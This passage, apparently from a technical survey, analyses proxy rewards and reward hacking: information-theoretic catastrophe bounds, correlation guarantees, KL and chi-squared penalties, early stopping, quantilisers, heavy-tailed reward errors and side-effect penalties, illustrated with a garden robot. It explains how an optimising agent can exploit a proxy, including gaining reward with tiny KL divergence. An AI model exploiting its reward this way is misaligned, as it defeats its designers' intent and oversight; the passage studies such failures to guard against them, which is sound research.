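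I(r*; r̃) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Each outcome has a highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over environments, and p is the largest of these averages. The term D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, which measures how different their probabilities are. The term σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an unrelated reward.

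Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a simpler case in which safe outcomes have a reward of 1 and unsafe outcomes have a reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe. Each outcome is also randomly assigned one of a million labels, and the environment makes only the outcomes with one particular label attainable. The agent goes to the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. Because the proxy is independent of the environment, it can't be tailored to that label. To do well, it has to rank a safe outcome first within a good share of the labels.

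Suppose the designer wants a safe result half the time. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being safe, and raising that to one in two takes at least 4 bits per label. The labels have nothing in common, so the proxy in effect has to contain separate instructions for each of the million cases, which takes at least 4 million bits.

Four million bits is only half a megabyte, which a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest, though, that describing a single outcome for a coding agent, including all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But the divergence term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. If one history in a thousand is safe, it takes about ten bits to pick out a safe one, however many terabytes each history contains.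 The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or any given outcome is very rarely attainable.

The theorem is compatible with the guarantee for errors that are small everywhere. Here the agent receives one reward for the whole outcome, so if a proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward for every outcome, regret is at most 0.1. If the best possible result is more than 0.1 above the threshold, optimising such a proxy avoids catastrophe, so the proxy must contain all the information that the theorem requires. Uniform closeness therefore protects the designer in this model, but she may be unable to supply enough information to achieve it.

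The third premise is unrealistic, since similar outcomes usually have similar values. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes form groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and different groups have unrelated values. The number p now refers to reaching any outcome in a group, so the bound is usually lower. They argue that the bound can remain high if the outcomes in a group are all attainable in the same environments, because having more outcomes then doesn't make the group easier to reach. This assumption matters a great deal, because if a capable agent could reach some broad group, such as "the grid keeps running normally", in almost every environment, p would be close to 1 and a million plans wouldn't be needed.

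The linear rewards in inverse reward design depart much further from the third premise. If 50 weights determine the value of every outcome, a designer can convey the whole reward in 500 bits by giving each weight to ten bits of precision. The theorem doesn't apply to rewards like these, and anyone who argues for using a short list of features is also arguing against its third premise.

The first premise conflicts more directly with inverse reward design, where the designer chooses her proxy for a particular training environment. If the agent later acts in that same environment, the proxy can depend on what is attainable there, and the bound no longer holds. In the example with a million labels, a designer who knew the attainable label could name the first safe outcome on its list, which takes about 11 bits on average instead of at least 4 million.

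The first premise may still hold if deployment takes place somewhere new. Suppose that, given the designer's true reward, the training garden provides no information about the deployment garden. Then a proxy tuned to the training garden is also independent of the deployment garden, however carefully she tuned it, so the first premise holds. The same is true of the company with the warehouse if each customer's home is a fresh draw from a range of homes that everyone already knows, because the company's tests provide no information about the particular home where a robot will end up.

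Tests in the warehouse can still be worthwhile. If homes are much alike, the same good outcomes can be reached in nearly all of them, so p is high and the proxy needs few contingency plans. Tests can also break the independence if they reveal new facts about deployment, as they would if the engineers tuned the reward in the customer's living room. The theorem is most worrying when an agent finds options in deployment that were neither present in the tests nor predictable from them. Marklund and colleagues assume here that the agent optimises without restraint, and they prove a more hopeful result for agents whose optimisation is limited.

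## Limiting optimisation so that a rough proxy suffices

If a designer can't make her proxy accurate everywhere, she can try to keep the agent where the proxy is accurate. One way is to choose a reference policy, behaviour that people already know and accept, and penalise the agent for departing from it. The proxy then mainly has to be accurate for behaviour close to that policy. But somebody has to supply the policy, and an agent that stays near it may miss much better behaviour.

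### What correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to be positively correlated with the true reward under a base policy. They also prove a lower bound on how much true reward an agent gains by optimising the proxy. Below, r without a star or tilde stands for the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy.

The first step is to standardise both rewards as before, using their averages and standard deviations under the base policy. The results, z* and z̃, each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy. The standardised proxy then splits into two parts:

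z̃ = r z* + e

The remainder e is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a variance of 1 − r². Suppose the agent now switches to a new policy. Averaging every term over the new policy's occupancy measure gives

proxy gain = r × true gain + average of e

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. The agent can therefore raise its proxy score either by doing better or by seeking out states where e is high. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of e to √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new occupancy measure departs from the old one. It equals K − 1, where K is the coverage coefficient from earlier with the base policy's behaviour as the data. It is 0 if nothing has changed and infinite if the agent goes anywhere the base policy never goes. Rearranging gives the theorem:

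true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, a departure of χ² = 4 guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.14. The guaranteed gain drops to zero at χ² = 5.3. At χ² = 9, the true reward is guaranteed only to fall by no more than about 0.34.

A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee, even though the bound divides by r. The standardised proxy has a variance of 1, so the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². The guaranteed true gain is therefore at most 0.63 × √χ² when r is 0.9, and at most 0.15 × √χ² when r is 0.3.

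In the garden, suppose again that the base policy takes routes A (dirt) and B (grass) in 49% of runs each and the lava route C in 2%. The proxy gives lava a weight of −1 instead of −4. If the choice of route counts as a single action, the true and proxy returns have a correlation of 0.92. A robot that always takes the lava route has a proxy gain of 2.73 and a χ² of 49, for which the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0. The true gain is exactly 0, because the lava route and an average run of the base policy both have a true return of −5. A robot that maximises the guarantee takes the dirt route in 84% of runs and the lava route in 16%. Its average true return is −4.16, compared with −4 for the best route.

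The theorem compares the agent only with the base policy, so the guarantee is weak if the base policy is poor. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any correlation below 1, there are environments where a policy could improve both the proxy and true rewards, yet the guaranteed improvement never rises above zero. In those environments, an agent that maximises the guarantee is protected from reward hacking but has no reason to depart from the base policy.

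For the company with the warehouse, the obvious base policy is the behaviour its engineers approved. But the theorem depends on the correlation in the environment where the robot acts, and the engineers can estimate it only in the warehouse. The robot must avoid anything in a customer's home that the approved behaviour would never touch. If that behaviour would run into something harmful there, the base policy is unsafe and the correlation measured in the warehouse may not hold.

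### Penalising where the agent goes

The most common penalty of this kind comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots. A program learns a reward from people's judgements of responses, and the chatbot is trained to maximise that reward minus a penalty for departing from the original language model. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the original to give each response.

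Two policies can take similar actions at each step and still visit very different states. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of leaving the path at each step and can't return. If training raises that chance to 1%, its actions at each step barely change, but its chance of leaving the path within 100 steps rises from 10% to 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad family based on actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward in every environment. They therefore penalise the χ² divergence between occupancy measures. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, the state is just the prompt, so a penalty on actions is equivalent to one on occupancy.

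They compared the penalties on five tasks. In each task, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy. In the chatbot task, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for the traffic and insulin tasks.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
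|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

The occupancy penalty, which keeps the policy near the base policy, allowed about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved in traffic control and insulin dosing, but only 11% in pandemic policy. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of decisions, and the good policies were presumably far from the base policy.

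These figures are for the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues found for each method, judged by the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer can't choose the strength this way, because she doesn't observe the true reward during training. They also found that policies trained with the original method still sometimes visited states that the base policy never visits. The method uses a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state than the base policy does, and that network was undertrained. More thorough training made these visits much rarer.

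Their own method, which plans for the worst reward with a given correlation, has a slightly stronger guarantee:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √((1 − r²)(χ² − (proxy gain)²))

With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the stronger guarantee is 0.90 instead of 0.63 at χ² = 1, but the two are almost equal at χ² = 4. For any positive proxy gain, both guarantees reach zero at the same χ², so the guaranteed improvement is larger under the stronger one but doesn't extend to any new cases.

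Liu and colleagues also tested how policies trained at one assumed correlation performed at others, using simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy. At each correlation, they drew 1,000 sets of feature weights and averaged each policy's return over the resulting rewards. The policy from their general method had the highest average return and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. A designer who guesses the correlation wrongly may therefore lose less with this method, though the evidence comes from two simulations.

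### Stopping before the true return falls

A designer can also limit optimisation by ending it early. Karwowski and colleagues study Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their version, optimising a proxy first raises the true return and then lowers it. They use the geometry of occupancy measures to explain when the designer should stop.

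Suppose the robot starts in the middle of the garden's triangle of policies, taking each route a third of the time, for a true return of −5. It then changes its policy in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest. The proxy return is −4 for dirt, −6 for grass and −2 for lava, so the robot shifts probability from grass to lava and leaves the dirt route alone. The true return rises to −4.67 by the time the robot stops taking the grass route and reaches the edge of the triangle. The robot can then raise the proxy return further only by moving along the edge, from dirt to lava, which lowers the true return back to −5.

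In larger environments, the solid of occupancy measures has many faces, and the path may bend each time it meets one. Each bend turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance. The risk also grows that the path points away from the true reward.

The stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy, some reward within θ of the proxy falls along the path when φ + θ exceeds 90°. Karwowski and colleagues express this as a test on the proxy's rate of increase. The agent stops at the first step where

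proxy gained ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the projected proxy

In the garden, the rewards are 60° apart, so sin θ is 0.87. The first leg follows the proxy, so the ratio of the proxy's rate of increase to the projected proxy's length is 1. Along the edge, the ratio is 0.5, which is below sin θ, so the robot stops at the bend. If the proxy's rate of increase never rises along the path, the bend is the point on the path with the best worst-case return over all rewards of the same size within the angle θ of the proxy.

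Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in randomly generated grid worlds and other small environments, with 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of these combinations. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were close together. In the garden, the robot stops at −4.67, although it could earn −4 by taking only the dirt.

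With this method, the designer has to supply θ but not a reference policy, since the agent can start by acting at random. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data if the proxy is learned, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Setting θ too high only makes the agent stop too soon, but setting it too low may leave no protection. With θ set to 20° in the garden, the robot would carry on until it always took the lava.

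A commenter on an online post by Karwowski and colleagues objected that Goodhart's law concerns generalisation rather than approximation. A proxy that is nearly right everywhere does limited harm, as the 2εH bound shows. In the familiar failures, the proxy is not even roughly right once behaviour changes. The commenter gave the example of the British offering a reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes.

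A reply on behalf of the paper attributed the disagreement to the fact that the angle weights all states and actions equally, whereas people judge a proxy by the behaviour they have in mind. In the garden, the cosine of the angle is 0.5, which is the correlation between the two returns when every route counts equally. Under the base policy that seldom takes the lava route, the correlation is 0.92. A designer who judged her proxy by that behaviour would think the two rewards were only about 23° apart, so the stopping rule would let the robot continue to the lava.

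The reply accepted that the method is most useful where somebody can keep estimating the distance during training. Another commenter worried that the rule would stop a game-playing agent before its first obstacle, because early progress also makes it more likely to fall into a pit, and some possible reward might favour falling. A low enough limit on the angle excludes rewards so strongly opposed to the proxy, but someone needs a good reason to set it that low.

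### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes limiting how much more likely any option can become than it is under a base distribution, such as a distribution over plans that a person might follow. A quantiliser ranks the options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in the base distribution's proportions. With q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

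Suppose the options have hidden costs that the proxy ignores. Each option the quantiliser keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. The expected cost therefore satisfies

expected cost of quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of base distribution

for any cost that is never negative. This bound requires no assumption about how good the proxy is. No other distribution that respects the same limit of 1/q on every option has a higher expected proxy score.

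In the garden, the base policy takes the lava route 2% of the time. With q = 0.5, the robot takes the lava route 4% of the time and the dirt route 96% of the time. Its true return is −4.04, close to the best possible. If a square of lava did 100 points of damage, the expected damage would be 2 points under the base policy and 4 points with q = 0.5, which is exactly the limit. With q = 0.02, the robot would always take the lava route.

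The cost bound limits harm but does not guarantee any benefit. To guarantee benefit, the designer needs something like the correlation result. If a quantiliser makes a single choice, χ² is 1/q − 1. The table shows the gains in standard deviations, assuming that the proxy's scores follow a normal distribution and that its correlation with the true reward is 0.9.

| Fraction kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
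|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 19 | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 |

The guarantee is best when the quantiliser keeps roughly the top fifth of options. If the true and proxy scores had a joint normal distribution, though, the true gain would be 0.9 times the proxy gain in every row. Keeping the top 1% would then gain 2.40, compared with 1.26 for the top fifth, so a designer who kept the top fifth to guard against errors that weren't there would give up nearly half the available improvement.

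For safety, the base distribution matters more than the proxy. If one in a thousand plans drawn from it is disastrous, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could choose a disastrous plan up to 10% of the time. The quantiliser should also choose among whole plans. If it instead chooses each action separately over 20 steps, with q = 0.5, a particular sequence of actions can become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing among whole plans with the same q limits this factor to 2, but requires a source of acceptable plans long enough for the task.

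### Errors with heavy tails

Whether harder selection helps depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as the true value plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if the chance of it exceeding a level t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and a light tail otherwise, as in the normal distribution.

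Suppose an option's proxy score is the sum of its true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option with a proxy score of 10 then has an expected true value of 5. If the error instead exceeds t once in t³ cases, an error above 10 occurs once in a thousand cases, while a true value above 5 occurs about three times in ten million. A score of 10 is then almost certainly due to error. Kwa and colleagues prove that under conditions like these, choosing at random among options above a rising threshold eventually gives no more true value than not selecting at all. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit. Raising the threshold is the same as lowering q in a quantiliser.

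A KL penalty has a similar weakness. In the example with the t³ tail, an error above a million occurs once in 10¹⁸ cases. If the agent raises that to once in 10,000, the average proxy score rises by at least 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.003. If the chance of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 100. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed proxy score, an agent can make its average score arbitrarily high while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the true value has light tails, its average ends up no higher than under the base policy. They extend the result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

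The χ² penalty is much more sensitive to rare events, and the same change to the t³ tail has a χ² of about ten billion. More generally, the average proxy score can't rise by more than √χ² standard deviations, so a small χ² rules out an enormous gain. This bound requires the proxy score to have a finite standard deviation under the base policy, and some heavy-tailed distributions don't have one.

The theorem on KL shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an agent's score and divergence would both grow under an ordinary KL penalty, which may still raise the true value. They consider failure more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. A bounded reward removes the problem, and a designer who writes her own proxy can bound it.

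Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models that score chatbot responses to see whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used both models to score 30,000 random strings, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normal in two of the three cases, but the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model scored unusually highly. A chatbot that used the best of these texts 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from its base model and gain less than 0.03 in reward. For these models, it did not seem possible to exploit the reward as the theorem describes, with a large gain for a small KL divergence.

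Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The result that light-tailed error leads to high true value also assumes that the error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. Their tests covered two fairly small models, so they provide little evidence about other rewards. For a hand-written proxy, the error's tail depends on what the designer overlooked, and she can't estimate it from tests that omit the same thing.

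### A little optimisation of a poor proxy

Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe theorem concerns unrestrained agents, but they also ask what a restrained agent can do with a proxy that carries very little information. Their reference distribution, P₀, is uniform over the best uninformed policies, those that earn the contemporary value. The agent picks a distribution over policies that maximises λ times its expected proxy return, minus the KL divergence from P₀, where λ is the optimisation pressure.

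They prove that for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy that carries no more than that amount and a pressure λ at which the agent does better than P₀, provided only that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value. They call this Goldilocks' law because the agent gains nothing without some pressure, but too much leads to catastrophe.

Slight optimisation pressure can raise the expected true return. The agent's distribution is proportional to P₀ × exp(λ × proxy return). As λ rises from zero, the expected true return initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and proxy returns under P₀. If the two are positively correlated there, a small enough positive λ must raise the expected true return. Laidlaw and colleagues also require a proxy to be positively correlated with the true reward, but over single states and actions instead of whole policies.

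In the garden, with each route equally likely under P₀, the true return rises from −5 to about −4.85 at λ = 0.5, then falls back to −5 as the robot comes to choose the lava route. If the lava did 100 points of damage, the covariance would be negative and any optimisation pressure would lower the true return.

The reference policy here takes the designer almost no effort, but its value may be low. For the humanoid robot with a random control program, the theorem guarantees only some improvement over lying on the floor. It doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right λ without observing the true reward. A chatbot's developers can start from a much better base policy, since a language model trained on human writing already does many useful things. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, and suggest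 that an agent that keeps learning people's preferences as it acts might avoid some of that loss.

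## The theorem that would justify the assumption

Each guarantee for an optimised proxy requires knowing a number, such as the largest error ε, the angle θ or the correlation r. A designer who has just finished testing her robot knows none of these. A theorem that justified the proxy-closeness assumption would start from how she works, derive a property of the proxy she is likely to write, and show that this property limits regret in deployment. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* calls for guarantees of this general kind, which are quantitative and based on assumptions that people can inspect.

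Several parts of such a theorem can be proved with short, standard arguments. These parts are not published results about reward design, but proving them shows which premises the assumption needs.

### How much a fallible designer loses in training

Suppose the designer chooses among n proxies. Let vᵢ be the true value, in training, of the behaviour that the i-th proxy produces, added up over all the environments she tests. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she picks proxy i with probability exp(βvᵢ) / Σ exp(βvⱼ). The sum includes a term for the best proxy, whose value is v_max, so this probability is at most exp(−β(v_max − vᵢ)). Any proxy that is more than t points worse than the best one therefore has a probability below exp(−βt). There are fewer than n such proxies, which gives

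P(loss greater than t) ≤ n exp(−βt)

With 1,000 proxies and β = 10, the designer has at most a 5% chance of losing more than about 1 point, because ln(1,000/0.05)/10 ≈ 0.99.

Differential privacy, the study of how to publish facts about a data set without exposing the people in it, uses the same formula. Its exponential mechanism publishes a randomly chosen answer, with better answers exponentially more likely. The standard proof that the mechanism rarely gives a bad answer is the argument above. A statistician who runs the mechanism chooses the equivalent of β, but a reward designer's β is a property of the designer that somebody has to estimate.

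Extra proxies weaken the bound slowly. Going from a thousand to a million raises t from 1 to 1.7. Extra features weaken it faster, since 50 weights with ten possible values each give 10⁵⁰ proxies and a t of 11.8. If the designer sets weights with sliders, n is infinite and the bound fails, but a similar argument works with the fraction f of proxies that come within s points of the best. She then loses more than s + t with probability at most exp(−βt)/f.

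In the earlier garden example, nine of the ten proxies lead to the dirt route, so f is only 0.1 for a designer who prefers the grass. At β = 1 and a loss of 2 points, the bound is 1.35, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. She writes a proxy for the wrong route about 55% of the time.

The bound compares proxies only with one another. Even with the best available proxy, the agent may earn less true reward than the best policy would, either because no weights express what the designer wants or because the agent plans badly. If this shortfall is g, the designer's regret in training is at most g + t.

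The exponential formula is convenient, but the later steps need only a limit on training regret and the probability that a designer exceeds it. This matters because there is evidence that real designers don't follow the formula. Researchers could measure both the limit and the probability with a calibration study like the one described earlier. If 59 randomly sampled designers all stayed within the limit, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one designer in twenty would exceed it on that task.

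### When training results carry over

Low regret in training is useful only if we can infer something from it about the choices a robot faces later. For linear rewards, there is an exact condition for this. A comparison here means the features of the route the robot takes minus those of a route it rejects. Its training error is the number of points by which the rejected route's true reward was higher, or zero if it wasn't higher.

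Suppose the proxy gives dirt −1 and grass −3, and the designer tests the robot in two gardens. In the first, the robot crosses four squares of dirt instead of two of grass. The difference between the chosen path and the alternative, written as (dirt, grass), is (4, −2). In the second, it takes a dirt path one square shorter than the alternative, a difference of (−1, 0). A deployment garden then offers three squares of dirt or two of grass, and the robot takes the dirt. This difference, (3, −2), is the sum of the two from testing. If both test choices were right under the true reward, the new choice must be right too. If each test choice was wrong by 0.1 points, the new one is wrong by at most 0.2.

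In general, write a deployment comparison d as a combination of training comparisons, d = Σ aⱼcⱼ, in which no multiplier aⱼ is negative. The true value of each cⱼ is at least minus its training error, so the true value of d is at least minus the same combination of errors. The set of comparisons that a designer can build in this way is called a cone. If every comparison between the robot's chosen route in deployment and an alternative lies in the cone, and A is the largest total of multipliers that any of them needs, then with probability at least 1 − n exp(−βt),

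deployment regret ≤ A(g + t)

This theorem has the desired form because it starts from a model of the designer and ends with a limit on regret. It doesn't involve the distance between the proxy's weights and the true ones. The factor A shows how errors grow with the size of the task. A choice between 40 squares of dirt and 20 of grass is the first training comparison scaled up ten times, so an error of 1 point in training allows a regret of up to 10 points.

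The theorem's guarantee can fail if a multiplier is negative. Suppose the deployment garden offers a route with five squares of dirt or one with two of grass. The robot takes the dirt because its proxy reward is −5 for that route and −6 for the grass. The comparison is (5, −2), which equals the first training comparison minus the second. The two training comparisons therefore span this direction, but the multiplier on the second is −1. If a square of grass is really worth −2.2, the robot chose correctly in both training comparisons, but the dirt route is now 0.6 points worse than the grass route.

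Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, shows that such failures are unavoidable. If a comparison lies outside the cone of finitely many training comparisons, some set of true weights makes the robot right in every training comparison and wrong in the one outside the cone. Multiplying those weights by a thousand keeps the robot right in training but makes its regret a thousand times larger, so the regret has no upper bound without further assumptions about the true weights.

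As the analysis of training environments showed, the span determines which differences in value a designer's proxies could eventually reveal. To work out what follows from a single proxy passing its tests, we need the cone. A proxy that gave grass −300 would have passed the same two tests, but it would send the robot across a hundred squares of dirt to avoid one of grass, and no combination of the tests supports that choice.

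A comparison that narrowly misses the cone may still be fairly safe. The comparison (5, −2) is the first training comparison plus a remainder of one extra square of dirt. If the designer knows that a square of dirt loses her at most 1 point, the regret can't exceed 1. In general, the limit on regret grows by the largest amount the remainder could be worth. For a route over lava, the remainder includes a square of lava, and the tests put no limit on what that is worth. To extend the guarantee, somebody has to supply a limit from outside the tests, which amounts to a small assumption of closeness in value.

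A robot with a list of its training comparisons can check the condition by solving a linear program, a routine optimisation problem. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that risk-averse planning in effect checks whether the trade-offs in a new environment resemble those in training. The cone gives "resemble" a precise meaning when rewards are linear and the designer's choices in training were correct.

### Training environments drawn at random

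Nobody can list all the comparisons that customers' homes will present. Another guarantee needs neither a list nor linear rewards, but it requires the training environments to be a random sample of the deployment environments. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), points to overfitting as a precedent. Developers want a program that learns from labelled examples to be accurate on new cases, but they can reward only accuracy on the examples, so the program's incentive is imperfect. Consistency theorems identify conditions under which the two accuracies converge as the number of examples grows.

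The same reasoning applies to proxies. If regret is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the designer's N environments are independent draws from the deployment distribution, we can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages. For one fixed proxy, the probability that average regret in deployment exceeds the sample average by more than ε is at most exp(−2Nε²). The designer chooses her proxy after seeing the sample, so the bound has to cover all n proxies at once. The probability that at least one of them exceeds its sample average by more than ε is at most n·exp(−2Nε²). With 1,000 proxies, 500 environments and a 5% chance that the bound fails, ε is √(ln(20,000)/1,000), or about 0.10.

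If the chosen proxy has no regret in any of the 500 environments, a slightly different argument lowers the limit on average regret to about 0.02. Otherwise, the designer would need 50,000 environments to reduce the margin from 0.10 to 0.01.

She also has to find a proxy with low regret in the sample, and the earlier bound depends on whether she judges proxies by their average or total value. If she uses the average value per environment, β = 10 gives a t of about 1, which is the whole scale. If she responds just as sharply to the total over all 500 environments, a loss of 1 point is only 0.002 per environment. A designer who responds to the total this way becomes more reliable with every test. Whether people do is an empirical question, and someone handling 500 environments might well become less reliable.

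The result concerns average regret across homes. If that average is 0.1, as many as one home in five could still have a regret of 0.5, so the average may matter little to a customer who lives in an unusual house.

The guarantee fails more completely on new terrain. The designer of the garden robot never thought of lava, so the distribution she sampled from didn't include it, and the theorem covers only gardens from that distribution. As Hadfield-Menell pointed out, people pick development environments deliberately. For the theorem to apply, a company would have to sample real homes, including those of customers it doesn't yet have.

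If one garden in a thousand contains lava, even a truly random sample of 500 gardens will miss it about 61% of the time. The inequality still holds, because one garden in a thousand can raise average regret by only 0.001. But regret here is measured on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. In the earlier example, lava caused a regret of 96 points. If that is the worst case, a margin of 0.10 is nearly 10 points, about five times the difference between the ordinary routes in the two-route garden. The theorem's bound on average regret can therefore hold despite rare disasters, and its margin is too wide to be informative about everyday behaviour.

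### Separating a safeguard from literal optimisation

Researchers usually assume that proxies are reasonable in order to motivate a method that improves on them. For this, the assumption must do more than limit regret. In the situations it allows, the safeguard must do well where literal optimisation may not. Under an assumption as strong as the cone condition with perfect training behaviour, a robot that follows its proxy literally has no regret, so a safeguard can only make it do worse. Under a very weak assumption, every method can fail badly, so there is no reason to prefer one. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* raises this issue by asking whether an agent that knows a bound on its proxy's error should simply maximise the proxy or do something better.

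If we assume only that the proxy led to perfect behaviour in training, worst-case regret can't tell us whether a literal or a cautious robot is better. In deployment, the robot can take route A, which crosses four squares of dirt, or route C, which crosses one of dirt and one of lava. The proxy gives lava a weight of −1, so a robot that follows it literally takes C, and its regret grows without limit as the true weight of lava falls. A cautious robot that avoids untested terrain takes A, but its regret has no limit either, because the "lava" could turn out to be gold.

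One remedy is to assume also that untested terrain is never worth more than zero. The cautious robot's regret is then at most 3, when lava is completely harmless, while the literal robot's regret is still unlimited. This assumption is a simple form of the lopsided prior that Hadfield-Menell and Filan discussed, and its plausibility varies with the task in the same way.

The other remedy is to measure losses against approved behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour. Suppose the deployment garden offers a fallback route with the same features as the one the designer approved in training. The robot leaves the fallback only if the new route's features minus the fallback's lie in the cone. If its training behaviour was truly the best available, the robot then never does worse than the fallback, whereas a literal robot can do worse by any amount.

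This rule is nearly the same as worst-case planning with the feature counts from training as the reference point, the version that worked best for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If the planner considers every set of weights under which the training behaviour was right, then by Farkas' lemma a departure from that behaviour is harmless under all of those weights if and only if it lies in the cone. The assumption behind inverse reward design therefore separates cautious planning from literal optimisation, provided the designer made no mistakes, the planner considers all the candidate weights, and a familiar fallback exists. The correlation bound for agents near a base policy gives a partial separation of the same kind, since it also guarantees improvement only over known behaviour.

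It is harder to show that a safeguard lowers regret on average. If the robot's prior and its model of the designer are both correct, no method has lower expected regret than maximising expected return, as long as the calculation includes the value of asking questions. A safeguard can then be justified only as a way to approximate that calculation with less computation.

### Side-effect penalties as a test case

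Side-effect penalties are a good test because their inventors designed them for a proxy that is reasonable but incomplete. Victoria Krakovna, who developed several of them, said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that a side effect is an impact on the environment that the agent's objective doesn't require. Her example is a robot that has to cross a room and breaks a vase it could have walked around.

The best-known penalty comes from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli. Besides the proxy, the agent has N auxiliary goals, which can be reward functions generated at random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well it could do on the i-th goal after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

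r̃(s, a) − (λ/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The penalty is therefore the average change in how well the agent could achieve the random goals, and λ sets its weight. Nobody has to tell the agent about vases, because breaking one makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, which changes how well the agent could do on many of those goals.

Arguments for such penalties rely on the intuition that the proxy was a sensible one to write. According to Hadfield-Menell on AXRP, inverse reward design defines this probabilistically, treating a reward as reasonable if it works well in a development environment. When he reads an example of a side effect, he often imagines a simpler environment where the harmful action wasn't possible, and supposes that the reward was designed there. For instance, the vase robot's designer might have tested the robot in an empty room.

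This definition lets us check whether attainable utility preservation separates from literal optimisation. Suppose the designer tested a robot on dirt paths, but the garden where it is deployed has a short route that knocks over a vase. The proxy reward is 2 points higher on this route. Suppose also that breaking the vase changes the robot's prospects on the auxiliary goals by 5 points on average, and that ordinary moves hardly change them. Whenever λ is above 0.4, the penalty outweighs the 2-point advantage and the robot walks round the vase, whereas a literal optimiser would break it.

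If we replace the vase with lava that does no lasting damage but that the designer doesn't want the robot in, the robot can do as much after crossing as before, so it gets no extra penalty, however large λ is. It crosses the lava just as the literal robot does, and if the true weight is −100, it has the same enormous regret. Hadfield-Menell drew this distinction in the interview. Penalties based on reachability make the robot avoid lava if it is bad because of how it affects what can happen next, but not if the designer merely left it out of the objective. A proxy can be reasonable by the standard of inverse reward design in both cases, so meeting that standard isn't enough to justify the penalty.

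The standard vase test doesn't reveal the difference, because almost anything presented as an impact measure will pass it. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* treats passing it as the minimum requirement.

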